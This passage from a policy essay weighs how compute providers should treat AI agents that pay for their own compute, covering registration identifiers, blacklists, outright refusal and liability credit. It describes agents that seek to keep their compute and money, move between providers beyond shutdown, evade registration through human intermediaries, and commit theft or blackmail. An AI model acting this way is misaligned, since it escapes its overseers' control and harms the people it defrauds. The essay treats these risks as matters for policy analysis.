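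Because of such gaps, Pearson and Cowen expect registration to catch mainly agents that were fairly law-abiding to begin with. Each additional provider that complied would still make it harder to operate outside the rule. However, a suspicious agent leaves records at a cooperative provider, and investigators may lose their best evidence if that provider refuses the agent and it moves to a less helpful one.

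### Agents that pay for their own compute

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao et al., 2026) discusses AI systems that could earn enough to sustain and extend their own operation. The policy writer Dean Ball adopted the term in an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional after the Hugging Face attack. He argues that the agents in that attack were rogue but not self-sovereign, because their weights stayed on OpenAI's hardware and somebody could have shut them down. A self-sovereign agent would move between providers, pay its own bills and have no human owner.

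Ball expects such agents to appear whatever governments do. Any capable agent with a long-term goal has a reason to protect its access to computing power and money, because it can't pursue the goal without them. Some people have also told Ball that they intend to release self-sustaining swarms. Ball is unsure whether there will be a few of these agents or an enormous number, since that depends on how profitable it is for an agent to work for itself.

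An agent would have to earn roughly what it costs to run. At the $2.50 per chip-hour assumed earlier, eight chips cost $20 an hour, or about $175,000 a year. That is a lot for a single agent, but the same chips could serve about 80 agents using a model with 100 billion parameters, and each would then need to earn only 25 cents an hour. Ball thinks competition would push pay for online piecework down to subsistence level, which would make crimes such as theft or blackmail more attractive.

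Ball opposes a total ban on self-sovereign agents because it would push even those willing to work legally into crime, much as the War on Drugs made some of the harms of the drug trade worse. Ball would instead give each agent a permanent identifier, like a US Social Security number. Most agents would have to be traceable to a human user. Agents without a human user could trade lawfully under their own identifiers, but a criminal agent would go on a blacklist and lose its assets.

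Ball would protect anonymous speech, including anonymous social media accounts, but would not allow anonymous cloud accounts with access to large-scale computing. Self-sovereign agents would also face restrictions on buying real estate and operating physical machinery. One version of the scheme would tie the identifier to the model, so that if agents running on one model committed enough crimes, all self-sovereign agents running on it could be blacklisted. Ball offers this as a way to encourage AI systems that help build future models to align those models well, but it would also punish agents that had done nothing wrong.

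The opposing view is that providers should refuse these agents altogether. Pearson and Cowen quote Shruti Rajagopalan of the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, who borrows from maritime law. Under that law, a ship without a nationality is not protected by any state. Rajagopalan would likewise treat an agent that can't show a registration as a "stateless vessel, presumptively unlawful", which every compliant provider may refuse. This rule would still let an ownerless agent register. But Rajagopalan also argues that only humans respond to the incentives the law creates, which is a reason to require a human behind every registration.

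Pearson and Cowen explore whether money could give agents those incentives, and their analysis exposes problems for Ball's plan. An agent whose assets are frozen loses only what it owns, so the threat would do little to deter an agent with $50. Requiring a large deposit before registration would help, but the agent would have to operate unregistered to earn it. An agent could also pay a person to open an account for it. A ban has the same problem, because the provider would see a genuine human customer.

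The disagreement depends largely on whether refusal would deprive agents of compute. If they can easily get it elsewhere, a ban mostly removes their lawful options, and Ball is right. If most of them would shut down for lack of hardware, the comparison with drugs is weak, because drug dealers don't rely on a supply controlled by a few large companies. The small amount of compute an agent needs supports Ball's view, while the larger hardware needs of the most capable models support a ban.

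I think refusing self-sovereign agents is the better starting point for compute providers. If no person is behind an agent's identifier, a victim has nobody to sue, and a provider can't tell a lawful agent from one that will obey the law only until it has more chips. Providers could soften the rule by letting a person or company take responsibility for an agent before refusing it. *Consider granting AIs freedom* goes much further than Ball and proposes eventually giving AI agents rights such as self-ownership and the ability to make contracts, but it acknowledges that this appears risky.

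### Large providers and approved deployers

Compliance has fixed costs, which large companies can bear more easily. Suppose that connecting to the registry, reviewing flags and hearing appeals costs any cloud company at least $500,000 a year. A company with a million customers would pay at least 50 cents per customer, and one with a thousand customers would pay at least $500. The smaller company might have to close or become a reseller for its larger rival, even if its customers never caused trouble.

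In *Who Owns the Machines?*, Duncan (2026) takes AI-powered hacking seriously but fears that a handful of companies will use public anxiety about AI to lock everyone else out of the technology. A registration rule could lock people out even if nobody intended it to. If websites and banks trust only agents from a few approved deployers, an agent running on an open model on someone's home computer won't be able to do much.

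The large cloud companies also sell their own agents. A company that can slow down or suspend unregistered agents could treat its competitors' customers more strictly than its own. Regulators could require it to apply the same rules to both groups and publish the number of flags, suspensions and successful appeals for each. The outside appeals body would also help, as long as the large cloud companies didn't choose its members.

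The concentration is also geographical. Reinsberg argues that if people can reach AI only on terms set in another country, they can lose access without having any say. Someone in a country with few data centres would depend on foreign providers to recognise their identity documents as well as their agent.

A registry could offer free certification to operators who run their own agents, as Let's Encrypt does for websites. This would remove a fee, but a small provider would still have to pay people to handle flags and appeals. Public money could support a shared service for that work, which would also make decisions more consistent.

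Chan and colleagues suggest voluntary standards, which would let providers and regulators find out what works before making anything compulsory. Small providers could wait until the tools were cheap. But malicious operators would not volunteer, and the standards would become compulsory in practice if every major bank and website required them.

A third remedy is for courts to count compliance in an operator's favour when they decide liability. Similarly, American health privacy law lets regulators consider an organisation's recognised security practices when they set fines. If the furniture maker's agent damaged a supplier's system, an accurate registry entry and a record of the agent's permissions could help show that the firm had taken reasonable care.

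This would be compatible with California's AB 316, which prevents people who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that it acted autonomously. Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge* explains that defendants can still dispute whether they caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable and whether others share the blame. A registered operator would have better records to support those arguments. The credit should be partial because full immunity would let a company register a dangerous agent and leave the victim to pay. The credit also wouldn't persuade operators to register if they never expect to appear in court.
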